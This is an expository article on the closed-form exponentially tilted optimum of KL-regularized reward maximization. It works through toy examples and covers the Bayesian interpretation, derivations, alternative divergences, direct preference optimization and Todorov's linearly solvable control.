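# The exponentially tilted optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization and its derivation as Bayesian inference

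## What is being maximized, and the formula for the answer

KL-regularized reward maximization is a way of training a probabilistic model, now usually a language model, so that its outputs score well while the model stays close to the one it started from. The quantity to maximize is the average score of the outputs minus a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the old one. Unusually for machine learning, this objective has an exact solution. The best model's probability for each output is the old model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the output's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, and since 2022 some researchers have argued that training a chatbot on human ratings in this way is itself a form of Bayesian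 inference.

### The model, the reward and the penalty

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. So for each prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y.

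A small example illustrates the formula. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every response is two tokens long. After some prompt, the base model π₀ opens with *a* 80% of the time. It continues with *a* 62.5% of the time after an opening *a*, and 95% of the time after an opening *b*. The four possible responses then have probabilities 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50 for *aa*, 0.30 for *ab*, 0.19 for *ba* and 0.01 for *bb*.

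"Base model" here means whichever model the penalty measures distance from. It need not be a model that has only been pretrained on Internet text. Such a model imitates everything in its data, including insults and falsehoods (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base model is most often one that engineers have already tuned to follow instructions.

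A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. It can come from an automatic checker, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to score the responses people choose higher. They then train the language model by trial and error to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

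The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn human comparisons into numerical rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's probability that a person prefers one response to another as exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. If the toy responses aa, ab, ba and bb have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4, the model predicts that people pick ba over ab 73% of the time and bb over aa 98% of the time. Only differences between rewards affect these predictions, so adding 10 to all four rewards would fit the same choices equally well.

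The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the average, under one distribution, of the log of its ratio to another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A model that always answers bb, which the base model produces one time in a hundred, has a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats from the base model.

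KL divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert notes, though people often call it "KL distance", and the order of the two distributions matters. RLHF puts the model in training first, so the average runs over that model's own responses. The divergence is therefore large when the model often gives responses that the base model would rarely give. Dropping a response that the base model often gives increases it much less. For example, if the base model answers aa half the time, a model that never answers aa but otherwise behaves like the base model has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. With the order reversed, the divergence would be infinite, because the average would run over the base model's responses, and the trained model could never give half of them. The direction used in RLHF is usually called reverse KL. It is also convenient to estimate, by drawing a response from the model in training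 and subtracting the base model's log-probability for it from the trained model's own.

Put together, the objective for a given prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL coefficient β is positive, and each nat of divergence from the base model reduces the objective by β units of reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to the base.

With β = 1, the unchanged base model has an average reward of 0.30 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.72 and no penalty, so its score is 0.72. Always answering bb gives a reward of 4 and a penalty of 4.61, for a score of −0.61. Always answering ba gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.66, for a score of 0.34. The base model scores highest of these three.

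Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always answer bb. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that a perfect reward would not prevent it, because even if bb really is the best response, a policy that maximizes reward alone never gives any other.

### The optimum

The best distribution for this objective is

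$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The normalizer Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is unique if β is positive and the rewards are bounded above, and the proof uses an identity called the Gibbs variational principle. Lambert informally calls π* the "reward-tilted reference", which means the same thing as "tilted optimum".

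In the toy example with β = 1, each response's base probability gets multiplied by the exponential of its reward:

| Response | π₀ | r | exp(r) | Weight π₀·exp(r) | π* = weight / Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.153 |
| ab | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.250 |
| ba | 0.19 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.404 | 0.430 |
| bb | 0.01 | 4 | 54.598 | 0.546 | 0.167 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 3.265 | 1.000 |

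The weights sum to Z = 3.265, and dividing each weight by Z gives the last column. The average reward under π* is 0.250 × 1 + 0.430 × 2 + 0.167 × 4 = 1.78, up from 0.72. The divergence from the base model is 0.60 nats, so the objective is 1.18, well above its value for any of the three candidates scored by hand.

The tilt makes bb, the response with the highest reward, almost seventeen times more likely than it was under the base model. But ba, with half the reward, is still two and a half times more likely than bb, because the base model gave it nineteen times bb's probability. The difference between two responses' rewards determines exactly how much the tilt changes their odds. In the base model, the odds of bb against aa are 1 to 50. Their rewards differ by 4, so the tilt multiplies those odds by exp(4) = 54.6, which makes bb slightly more likely than aa.

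Z cancels in any such comparison between two responses, which is useful because nobody can compute Z exactly for a real model. A continuation of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, an ordinary size for a 2019 experiment, allows more than 10¹¹² different responses. Rafailov and colleagues used the cancellation to build a training method, direct preference optimization. They rewrite the Bradley–Terry probability in terms of π* and π₀, without Z, and fit the language model to human comparisons without a separate reward model.

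### The same arithmetic as Bayes' rule

Updating a belief also means multiplying a list of probabilities by a list of factors and then rescaling. Suppose a lamp goes out. From experience, its owner puts the probability of a blown bulb at 0.80, a tripped fuse at 0.15 and a power cut at 0.05. Then she notices that the radio in the next room is dead too. If the bulb has blown, a dead radio would be a coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.01. If a fuse has tripped, the probability is about 0.5, depending on the wiring. If there is a power cut, it is 1.

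Multiplying gives 0.008, 0.075 and 0.050, which sum to 0.133. Dividing by that sum gives 0.06 for the bulb, 0.56 for the fuse and 0.38 for the power cut. The starting probabilities are the prior, the probability of the observation under each hypothesis is the likelihood, the sum 0.133 is the evidence, and the revised probabilities are the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the evidence.

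The formula for π* is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and Z as the evidence, so the tilted optimum is the posterior. In the toy example, ba resembles the tripped fuse. Each was fairly plausible to begin with and is favoured by the new information, and each ends up ahead of a candidate that fits that information better but was unlikely from the start.

Likelihoods of this kind are probabilities and so cannot exceed one, but exp(4) is 54.6. Subtracting 4 from every reward brings all the factors to one or below without changing π*, because it multiplies every weight and Z by the same constant. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, still prefers the term "pseudo-likelihood". The term is apt because nobody has observed anything and the factors come from a score that somebody chose.

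### How the objective came into language modelling

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the objective to neural networks that generate sequences, and they say they were the first to use it to improve a pretrained one. They took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while being penalized for deviating from a "prior policy". In their first experiment, they trained a network to predict the next note on melodies from 30,000 songs, but 63% of the notes it generated belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. They kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior policy and trained another copy on rewards for following the rules of a composition textbook, with a penalty of 100 points for each excessive repetition. This training nearly eliminated the excessive repetition.

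Without the KL term, a network trained on the musical rewards alone, with no prior policy, ended up playing notes to which the frozen copy gave a typical probability of about 0.026. Random playing would achieve the same, since there are 38 possible actions at each step. All three versions that used the prior policy stayed closer to what the original network had learned from real songs, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original's. The gain was smaller in a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, where the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%.

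(Lambert's 2026 lecture, Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, cites *Sequence Tutor* as an application to dialogue agents. Its experiments were on melodies and molecules; dialogue came in later work by Jaques.)

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the same penalty with a reward learned from people. They asked annotators to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on r − β·log(π/π₀), whose average is the objective above. They used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the language model in the region where the reward model is still accurate. In their style tasks, they also relied on it for coherence and relevance, since they asked annotators to judge only style. With 5,000 comparisons,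 people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues also stated the tilted optimum, without proof, and used it to measure how close their trained models came to it. In a test where they knew the reward function exactly, they drew many continuations from the base model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate how much reward the ideal model would earn at each level of divergence. Their trained models fell clearly short of this estimate after two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences, because the responses that dominate π* were too rare among base-model samples.

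In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues presented supervised tuning, reward modelling and KL-penalized reinforcement learning as the standard RLHF pipeline. The same objective covers rewards from automatic checkers; Fan notes that only the source of r differs. The KL penalty has become less common with checker rewards, though. Lambert reports in his textbook that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026, but he says in the lecture that developers of reasoning models often dropped it, and that the recipes for the recent models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. Without the penalty, β is zero and the objective has no tilted optimum.

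### Notation

Papers write this formula with different symbols and don't all put the coefficient in the same place. Most of the works above use β for the coefficient on the KL term, so the reward enters the exponent as r/β. Jaques and colleagues instead divide the reward by a constant c and leave the KL term with no coefficient. Multiplying their objective by c shows that c is equivalent to β. The coefficient is λ in *GIFT* (2026) and τ in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026).

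Other papers use β for the reciprocal, so the reward enters as β·r. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), β = 0 gives the base model and infinite β gives plain reward maximization, the opposite of the usage here. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) use the same convention, though the latter calls β the temperature even as it multiplies the reward like an inverse temperature.

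| Source | Symbol | Exponent | A larger value gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, Fan | β | r/β | a model closer to the base |
| Jaques and colleagues | c | r/c | a model closer to the base |
| *GIFT* | λ | r/λ | a model closer to the base |
| *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* | τ | r/τ | a model closer to the base |
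| *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* | β | β·r | more weight on reward |

Mixing up the two conventions can cause a large error. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 when they trained a model to summarize news articles. In their convention, a response with a reward of 2 has its base probability multiplied by exp(20), about 485 million, before normalization. Under the inverted convention, the factor would be exp(0.2), about 1.22.

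## Deriving the formula from the Gibbs variational principle

The formula for π* follows from one fact about KL divergence: it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This fact, known as Gibbs' inequality, comes from a simple property of logarithms, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. For any two distributions π and q, setting t = q/π and averaging under π gives

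$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_y \pi\log\frac{q}{\pi}\;\le\;\sum_y \pi\Big(\frac{q}{\pi}-1\Big)=\sum_y q-\sum_y\pi\;\le\;0$$

The sums run over the responses with positive probability under π. On those responses, π sums to one and q sums to at most one, which gives the last step.

### The proof by rewriting

The proof resembles completing the square in school algebra. It rearranges the objective until everything that depends on π sits inside a single term whose best value is obvious. For a fixed prompt,

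$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\sum_y \pi\, r-\beta\sum_y\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\\
&=\beta\sum_y\pi\Big[\frac{r}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big]\\
&=\beta\sum_y\pi\log\frac{\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}}{\pi}\\
&=\beta\sum_y\pi\log\frac{Z\,\pi^*}{\pi}\\
&=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line factors out β and combines the terms into one average. The third writes r/β as log exp(r/β), which puts the reward and the base model in the same fraction. The fourth uses the definition of π* to replace π₀·exp(r/β) with Z·π*. In the last line, log Z comes out of the average because it is the same for every response, and the remaining term is −β times a KL divergence.

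Only KL(π‖π*) depends on π. It is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimal policy, with J(π*) = β·log Z. Any other policy scores lower by β·KL(π‖π*). J(π)/β is therefore a lower bound on log Z, which is the log evidence in Bayesian terms.

Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula this way in an appendix. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, instead starts from KL(π‖π*), shows that it equals KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[r]/β + log Z, and rearranges. He calls the result the Gibbs variational principle.

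We can check this with the toy example from the previous section. At β = 1, log Z = log 3.265 = 1.183, so any policy's score and its divergence from π* should add up to 1.183.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from π₀ | Score J | KL from π* | Sum of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 1.778 | 0.595 | 1.183 | 0 | 1.183 |
| Each response a quarter of the time | 1.750 | 0.654 | 1.096 | 0.088 | 1.183 |
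| Base model, untrained | 0.720 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.463 | 1.183 |
| Always ba | 2.000 | 1.661 | 0.339 | 0.844 | 1.183 |
| Always bb | 4.000 | 4.605 | −0.605 | 1.789 | 1.183 |

(The author of the table computed the sums before rounding.)

A policy that always gives the same response y scores r(y) + β·log π₀(y). None of the four single-response policies scores above 0.34, but choosing among the four responses at random scores 1.10 because a mixture stays much closer to the base model. The untrained model in the table scores 0.463 below the optimum, so training on these rewards at β = 1 can improve the score by at most that much.

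The shortfall also measures the loss from training against the wrong reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use it to study cases where a cheap automated judge stands in for an expert. Suppose the judge gives bb a reward of 4 but an expert would give it 0. Training on the judge's scores leads to the same π* as before, which answers bb 17% of the time. By the expert's scores, that policy earns 1.11 on average and 0.51 after the penalty. The best possible policy would get 1.00 after the penalty, and the untrained base model gets 0.68. Training has therefore made the model worse, even though the judge is wrong about only one in a hundred of the base model's responses. The paper analyses a similar case with one good output and many rare bad ones, and shows that exposing the judge's errors by labelling the base model's outputs would take a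 very large number of labels.

### When the proof holds

β must be positive. At β = 0 the penalty disappears and any mixture of the top-reward responses is optimal. With a negative β the algebra still goes through, but the last term changes sign, so the tilted distribution becomes the worst policy instead of the best.

Z must also be finite. It always is when there are finitely many possible responses, which Dandapanthula and colleagues ensure by limiting responses to a maximum length. Fan assumes instead that rewards are at most some constant B, so Z is at most exp(B/β).

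If neither assumption holds, there may be no optimum. For example, suppose the base model stops with probability 1/2 after each token and the reward is one point per token. A policy that always writes n tokens has reward n and divergence n·log 2, about 0.69n. At β = 1 its score is about 0.31n, which grows without limit with n, and Z is infinite. Z is finite only when β exceeds 1/log 2, about 1.44.

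A third condition is that the optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the base model π₀, however high its reward. Otherwise the KL divergence would be infinite and the score would be minus infinity.

The proof also allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions. The identity still holds for these, so the best of them is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes RLHF as fitting a model to a target distribution that the reward and the base model define implicitly.

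### The proof by Lagrange multiplier

The rewriting proof confirms an answer that somebody already has. Calculus finds the answer from scratch. The problem is to choose the numbers π(y) that maximize J, given that they sum to one. The standard method adds the constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier λ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_y\pi\,r-\beta\sum_y\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+\lambda\Big(1-\sum_y\pi\Big)$$

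At the maximum, a small change in any one π(y) leaves this expression unchanged, so its derivative is zero:

$$r-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+1\Big)-\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-(\lambda+\beta)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every response, and since the probabilities sum to one, it must be 1/Z. This gives π* again. So far we know only that the slope is zero at π*, but Fan notes that the objective is strictly concave (it curves downward in every direction), so π* is the only maximum.

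Probabilities must also be nonnegative, but the method can leave out this constraint because the derivative of the penalty goes to minus infinity as π(y) approaches zero. Giving a little probability to a response that has none therefore always improves the objective, provided the base model gives that response some probability.

Rearranging the derivative condition shows that, at the optimum, r − β·log(π*/π₀) equals β·log Z for every response. The first term is the reward for the response, and the second is the penalty for giving it more often than the base model does. In the toy example, aa has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −1.183, because π* gives it less often than π₀ does, while bb has a reward of 4 and a penalty of 2.817. Reward minus penalty is 1.183 for both. If this difference were larger for one response than for another, the policy could raise its score by giving that response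 more often.

### Free energy, and the theorem of 1975

The principle is named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs and comes from the study of heat. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution over its states that minimizes its free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is). Each state then has probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature).

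A response corresponds to a state, its negative reward to the state's energy, and β to the temperature. If the base model gives N responses equal probability, KL(π‖π₀) is log N minus the entropy of π, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing free energy. A non-uniform base model corresponds to a system whose states already differ in energy before the reward is added.

The mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan proved a general version in the 1970s, and *GIFT* cites their 1975 paper for it. For any function g whose exponential has a finite average under π₀,

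$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{g}\big]=\max_{\pi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big\}$$

Setting g = r/β gives the result above, divided by β. The theorem covers continuous quantities as well as lists of responses. Lu applies it to the whole random path that a diffusion model follows as it turns noise into an image, and the proof is the same.

The same inequality gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀) ≥ E_π[g] − log E_π₀[e^g], for any function g. In the toy example with g = r, any policy with an average reward of 3 must therefore have a KL divergence of at least 3 − 1.183 ≈ 1.82 nats from the base model.

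In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues interpret the trade-off as a theory of decision-making. A perfectly rational agent picks the best option, however much effort it takes to find. A boundedly rational agent starts with default choice probabilities and must expend effort to change them. They take their measure of this effort from physics, where squeezing a gas particle into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p. More generally, moving from the default distribution to a new one takes work equal to a constant times the KL divergence between them, and the constant plays the role of β. In one of their examples, a particle is equally likely to be in either of two states, and forcing it always to be in one of them takes work equal to the constant times log 2.

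This is one reason an agent might face a KL penalty. It applies less well to language models, because a trained model needs as much computation per token as its base model, however large the KL divergence between them. Neither proof depends on this interpretation.

### A budget gives the same answer as a penalty

Instead of charging for divergence, one could set a limit on it: find the policy with the highest average reward among those with KL(π‖π₀) ≤ δ. The solution has the same form, with β as the multiplier for the limit. Take any β and its tilted optimum π*, and let δ be the divergence of that π* from the base model. For any policy within the budget,

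$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=J(\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\;\beta\log Z+\beta\delta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$$

The inequality holds because J never exceeds β·log Z and the policy's divergence is at most δ. Equality requires π = π*. So the tilted optimum has a higher expected reward than any other policy whose divergence from the base model is no larger.

It remains to show that some β matches each budget. The divergence of π* from π₀ rises as β falls, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π*, divided by β. In the toy example, it rises from 0 towards 4.61 nats, the divergence of the policy that always answers bb. A budget of one nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.81 and an average reward of 2.14. With a budget above 4.61 nats, the limit has no effect, and the best policy always answers bb.

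Multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimum for a fixed β but not for a fixed divergence budget, because the β that matches the budget also grows tenfold. When there are many prompts, a limit on the average divergence gives one β for all of them, as the penalty does, while a separate limit for each prompt gives each its own β.

The budget problem can be reversed by fixing the average reward and finding the policy closest to the base model that achieves it. Go and colleagues describe a use of this that fixes the averages of text properties. For instance, developers might want half of the people a model mentions to be women, which cannot be expressed as a score for a single response. The closest distribution that meets such targets is π₀ multiplied by exp(λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …), where each φ is a measured property and the λs are chosen so that the average of each property matches its target.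 This is again an exponential tilt, with the weighted sum of properties in place of r/β.

### Other penalties give other shapes

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. To see this, replace the penalty with a general f-divergence:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi_0\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives the KL divergence, (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and −log u gives the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work out the optimum for the whole family. The Lagrange argument is the same as before, and where no probability is forced to zero it gives

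$$\pi=\pi_0\cdot(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimum still multiplies the base probability by a factor that grows with the reward, but the form of that factor depends on f. For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, whose inverse is an exponential. For chi-squared, f′(u) = 2(u − 1), so the factor is 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), which is linear in r, or zero where that expression is negative. For the reversed KL divergence, the factor is β/(λ − r), with λ above the highest reward.

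These are the optima for the toy example with β = 1:

| Response | Reward | π₀ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0.50 | 0.153 | 0.320 | 0.125 |
| ab | 1 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.342 | 0.100 |
| ba | 2 | 0.19 | 0.430 | 0.312 | 0.094 |
| bb | 4 | 0.01 | 0.167 | 0.026 | 0.682 |

The same β isn't equally strict under different penalties, so the general pattern matters more here than the exact percentages. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio π/π₀, so it heavily penalizes making a rare response common. Always answering bb has a chi-squared divergence of 99, compared with a KL divergence of 4.61. The reversed KL divergence mainly penalizes dropping common responses and penalizes promoting a rare one very little, so bb ends up with 68% of the probability.

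With a weaker chi-squared penalty, the optimum can give some responses zero probability. At β = 0.25, the probabilities are 0 for aa, 0.336 for ab, 0.593 for ba and 0.071 for bb. The base model's most likely response is aa, and a KL penalty with finite rewards could never reduce its probability to exactly zero.

Only the KL penalty keeps the odds between two responses independent of all the others. Under the other penalties, the multiplier depends on λ, which depends on every reward. For λ to cancel from the ratio of two multipliers whatever its value, the multiplier has to be an exponential function, which makes f′ a logarithm plus a constant and the penalty a multiple of the KL divergence. Bayes' rule has the same property, since new evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, regardless of the other hypotheses. The Bayesian interpretation of the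 optimum therefore depends on the choice of penalty. Under a chi-squared penalty, for example, the optimum is not π₀ multiplied by a likelihood that depends on each response alone.

Go and colleagues also compare divergences, but they fix the target distribution and vary the divergence that measures how far the trained model is from it. If the model can represent the target exactly, the target minimizes every divergence they consider. Their networks couldn't represent it exactly, and no divergence was best across all thirteen tasks, though the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, often struck a good balance. Their results concern how well training approximates a target and don't show how a different penalty would change the target.

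### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Anyone who has the optimal model and the base model can recover the reward, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the toy example, π* produces bb 16.72 times as often as the base model does. The log of 16.72 is 2.817, and adding log Z = 1.183 gives the reward of 4.

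The direct preference optimization of Rafailov and colleagues starts from this equation, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the closed-form solution the key idea of the method. Both rewards in a Bradley–Terry comparison contain the same β·log Z(x), so it drops out, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}\right)$$

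Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. A language model can compute everything on the right for a given response. Training replaces π* with the current model π and adjusts π to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The model's implicit reward is β·log(π/π₀).

Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a strength proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. At the start, π equals π₀, every implicit reward is zero, and the model predicts a fifty-fifty choice for every pair. If training reaches the π* of the toy example, the model predicts that people choose bb over aa 98.2% of the time. A comparison in which someone chose bb then gets a weight of 0.018, and one in which someone chose aa gets 0.982. If people do choose bb 98.2% of the time, the many small updates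 toward bb balance the few large updates toward aa, and the model stays where it is. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, training can cause the language model to degenerate.

The missing constant doesn't matter because it affects neither the predicted choices nor π*. Rafailov and colleagues show that the method can represent any reward, up to such a constant, if the base model gives every response nonzero probability. The constant also cancels for rankings of several responses. The method assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they don't, the reward it recovers is only the best fit to their choices.

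Other penalties also allow this. For a general f-divergence, the inverted formula is r = β·f′(π/π₀) + λ, and λ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, just as β·log Z does. Wang and colleagues use this to extend direct preference optimization to the reversed KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and others. Their proof requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which guarantees that the optimum gives every response some probability. Chi-squared does not meet this condition. In the example with β = 0.25, aa had a probability of zero and would have had the same probability with any reward up to 0.44, so its reward cannot be recovered from the trained model.

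## The same formula in linearly solvable control

KL control, from which Jaques and colleagues took their objective, studies how to steer systems that move partly at random, such as a robot arm, a car or a packet of data crossing a network. The controller acts one step at a time, and the best choice at each step is an exponential tilt of the probability distribution the system would follow without control. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the same kind of tilt over whole sequences of events. A language model writing a response is an unusually simple special case.

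### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process is the standard model of choosing actions over time. At each step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s and incurs a cost ℓ(s,a), and the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Control theorists usually minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, and a cost is a reward with its sign changed. The agent tries to minimize the expected total cost of reaching a goal state.

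The cheapest action now may lead somewhere expensive, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. The usual remedy is the cost-to-go v(s), the expected total cost from state s onward if the agent acts optimally. An agent that knows v only has to look one step ahead. The cost-to-go satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[v(s')\big]\Big\}$$

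This is hard to solve because v appears on both sides with a minimization in between. The best action at s depends on the cost-to-go at the next states, which depends on the best actions there, and in general finding a best action requires trying them all. Policy iteration, a common algorithm, starts with a guessed rule for choosing actions, solves a set of linear equations for the cost of following that rule, uses the result to improve the rule, and repeats the last two steps.

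### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

In *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, Todorov (2006) removed the search by redefining the actions. An instruction such as "go left" matters only through the probabilities it gives to the next states, so he let the agent choose those probabilities directly. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) develops the idea at greater length.

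The system has passive dynamics p(s′|s), which describe how it moves when nobody controls it. The agent can replace them with any other distribution u(s′|s), at a cost of

$$\ell(s,u)=q(s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Here q(s) is the cost of being in state s, which can be any function. The KL term is the control cost, and it is zero when the agent leaves the transition probabilities at p. The agent also can't make any move that has zero probability under p, which stops it from jumping straight to the goal.

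With this cost, the Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s)=q(s)+\min_u\Big\{\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,p\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim u}\big[v(s')\big]\Big\}$$

The expression in braces is the KL-penalized objective with its sign reversed. The passive dynamics take the place of the base model, −v(s′) takes the place of the reward, and β is 1. By the Gibbs variational principle, the best u is therefore p tilted by exp(−v), and the minimum is minus the log of the normalizer. Todorov calls exp(−v(s)) the desirability of a state and writes it z(s), since it is large where the remaining cost is small. Writing G[z](s) for the average of z over the next states under the passive dynamics, the solution is

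$$u^*(s'|s)=\frac{p(s'|s)\,z(s')}{G[z](s)},\qquad z(s)=e^{-q(s)}\,G[z](s)$$

Substituting the minimum back into the Bellman equation and exponentiating both sides gives the equation for z. It contains no minimization, and it is linear because the desirability of each state is a weighted sum of the desirabilities of its neighbours, with weights known in advance. A system with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns. These need to be solved only once, whereas policy iteration solves a system of that size for every rule it tries. According to Todorov, the total work is equivalent to half a step of policy iteration.

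His simplest example is a coin toss. The coin is fair when left alone. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The desirabilities are e⁻¹ = 0.368 for heads and 1 for tails, so the optimal probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.368 / (0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.27. The expected total cost is then 0.38, of which 0.27 comes from heads and 0.11 from the KL divergence. Leaving the coin fair has an expected cost of 0.50. Forcing tails every time avoids the cost of heads, but the KL divergence is log 2, so the total cost is 0.69.

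The numbers from the coin toss also appear in a multi-step problem. Suppose an uncontrolled robot at a junction goes straight to the goal half the time and into a side room the other half. The side room's only exit leads to the goal, and every step costs 1. The cost-to-go is therefore 1 from the side room and 0 from the goal, so the robot at the junction faces the same choice as in the coin toss. It should enter the side room 27% of the time, and its cost-to-go is 1 + 0.38 = 1.38. If both routes led straight to the goal, the cost-to-go would be exactly 1, because the robot would need no steering. States with many good routes have a lower cost-to-go than states with only one, which Todorov describes as a preference for error tolerance.

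Multiplying the step costs by a large number ρ makes the steering cost negligible, so the method finds shortest paths. At ρ = 40 the junction's cost-to-go is 40.69. Dividing by 40 gives 1.017, which rounds down to 1, the correct number of steps. Todorov tried this on a 2003 map of internet routers, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links, to find the distance from every node to one destination. The true distances ran from 1 to 15. With ρ = 40, rounding down gave the right distance at every node, and the method ran about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard way of solving the Bellman equation, with both programs equally optimized. He had not yet thoroughly compared it with algorithms designed specifically for shortest paths, but he suspected they would also be slower.

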